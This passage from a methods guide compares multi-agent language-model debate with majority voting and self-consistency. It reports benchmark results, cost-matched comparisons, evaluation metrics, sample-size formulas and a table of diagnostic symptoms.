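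Members that can recognise good answers break the second assumption. If each right answer in the example added 1.5 to its option's weight and three of the five answers were right, belief in the right answer would rise to 7.5/11.5, or 65 percent. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief rises when agents weight answers by a confidence score that tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same upward drift by training agents to critique their peers more accurately in private. The martingale result therefore implies that an arguments-only exchange helps only if its members can tell sound arguments from unsound ones better than chance.

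Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. The table shows average accuracy. For debate, it gives the result of the best of the nine versions they tried.

| | One agent | Best debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's result depends on one benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99 percent and this version of debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the two averages are almost equal, at 73.2 and 73.4 percent. For Llama, the vote is still about 2 points ahead when the arithmetic problems are excluded. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and one round of debate scored within a point of each other.

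The martingale prediction fits these experiments only roughly. Between the first and fifth debate rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less on four benchmarks but fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent on formal logic. On arithmetic, much of the change had already happened by the end of the first round, when the agents averaged 54.0 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for one agent working alone.

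The way a program extracts final answers can also change which method scores higher. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3 percent and the vote 67.0 percent under an extraction rule from earlier research. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote 94.0 percent. A test of an exchange should use such a format in every arm and include a manual check of a sample of the answers marked wrong.

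### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate with three members and three rounds generates nine responses. Another method, called self-consistency, could use the same number by taking a vote among nine independent attempts. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 open models.

| | One attempt | Debate, three members and three rounds | Vote of nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
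| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single attempt, but the vote did as well or better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because members had to read one another's responses. Results were similar when teams mixed models: 80 teams of three different models were on average 1.04 points less accurate after debating than a vote of nine attempts from the same models. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, so designers who use debate have little reason to add further rounds.

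Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 combinations of model, task, token limit and group size. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93 percent of them, and debate did significantly better in only 0.5 percent. The gap was largest with low token limits and almost disappeared with high ones.

A fair test also compares debate with a single model. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one model the same number of reasoning tokens as a whole debate, on questions that require combining several facts. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single model 29.0. With 500, the single model was slightly ahead, at 39.0 percent to 38.0. Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini models often showed much less reasoning in one call than the limit allowed, while several calls produced more. A designer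 should therefore count the tokens each system used rather than rely on the limit.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion with Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger than most of the other models. At similar estimated computing times, their best debate scored 70.0 percent on MMLU-Pro and their best self-consistency vote scored 68.7 percent. Each score was the best of several settings, and the 1,000 questions they used are too few to establish a 1.3-point difference.

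In all these debates, the models could see each other's answers. Sharing only arguments might work better, but it must also beat a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Panel accuracy or Brier score | Score the panel's combined answer, not its members' |
| Harmful adoption | Of the right first answers, the share that changed to a peer's wrong answer |
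| Beneficial adoption | Of the wrong first answers with at least one correct peer, the share that became right |
| Correlation of errors | Mark each member's final answers right or wrong, then average the correlations between pairs of members |
| Cost per question | Tokens read and written, including first answers and any editing |

Every figure needs its counterpart from the control. Errors, for instance, are correlated even without an exchange because some questions are hard for everyone.

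Correlated errors limit what extra members add to a vote, just as they do for averaged forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues use the standard formula

effective number of votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where ρ is the correlation between members. Five members with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent votes, and with a correlation of 0.6 they are worth about 1.5.

Individual gains can be lost in the vote for this reason, and also because members may correct their answers to questions the panel already had right. Suppose three of five members are right on each of two questions. After an exchange, all five are right on the first question but only two on the second. Individual accuracy has risen from 60 to 70 percent, while the panel has gone from two correct answers to one. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, members changed 7.6 percent of their answers from wrong to right and 4.0 percent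 from right to wrong, yet the debates did no better than voting.

Another useful measure is the share of questions on which at least one member was right but the panel was wrong. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, this share reached 32.3 percent. A large share means the panel has correct answers it isn't using. If the share is close to zero, no exchange of existing answers can help much.

When a panel reports probabilities, the Brier score can reveal overconfidence that accuracy does not measure. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that combining two debating models' confidence as if their evidence were independent gives too high a figure. They therefore multiply the combined log odds by a discount between 0 and 1, which they choose using separate questions with known answers. A discount of 0.6 would lower a combined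 confidence of 94 percent to 84 percent. In their tests, the discount improved the Brier score without changing which answers the system chose.

### How many questions a test needs

When two arms answer the same questions, only the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better. Let D be the share of such questions and d the difference in accuracy to be detected. For 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size) at the 5 percent significance level, the number of questions is approximately

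n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / d² ≈ 7.85 × D / d².

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the control and the full exchange differed in correctness on 214 of 4,900 questions, or 4.4 percent. Detecting a one-point difference at that rate takes 7.85 × 0.0437 / 0.01², or about 3,400 questions. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many.

With 200 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is √(7.85 × 0.0437 / 200), or about 4 points. The two arms would differ on only about nine questions, and one arm would have to win at least eight of them. If the arms differed on 20 percent of questions, the smallest detectable difference would be about 9 points. A 200-question test can therefore detect a protocol that does serious damage, but it can't show that two reasonable protocols are equally good.

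A designer can run fewer exchanges by collecting first answers to every question and holding exchanges only where members disagree. Hao and colleagues' panels disagreed on about a fifth of their questions, so a test with 3,400 questions would need exchanges on roughly 730. This assumes that unanimous panels would keep their answers.

Scoring probabilities can require fewer questions than scoring right-or-wrong answers, because every question contributes some information. The formula becomes n = 7.85 × s² / d², where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two arms' Brier scores on a single question. If s is 0.10, detecting an average difference of 0.01 takes about 785 questions. The designer can estimate s, or D for right-or-wrong answers, from a small pilot. The designer should choose the main comparison before the test begins, because four arms and several measures give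 many chances to find a difference by luck.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fast agreement, flat accuracy | Members follow the majority | Harmful and beneficial adoption, compared with the control |
| Many changed answers in every arm | The instruction to reconsider unsettles the model | The control with a more neutral prompt |
| Members improve but the vote doesn't | Corrections come where the majority was already right, or errors have become more alike | Wrong majorities overturned, correlation of errors |
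| Arguments-only and full exchanges give nearly identical answers | The reasons reveal the verdicts | The leakage check |
| Accuracy drops sharply in later rounds | Transcripts have outgrown the context window | Empty or cut-off answers |
| Confidence rises and the Brier score gets worse | Members count shared evidence more than once | Sources cited by several members |
| The exchange beats one model but not an equal-cost vote | The gain comes from having more attempts | Whether a vote alone would do |
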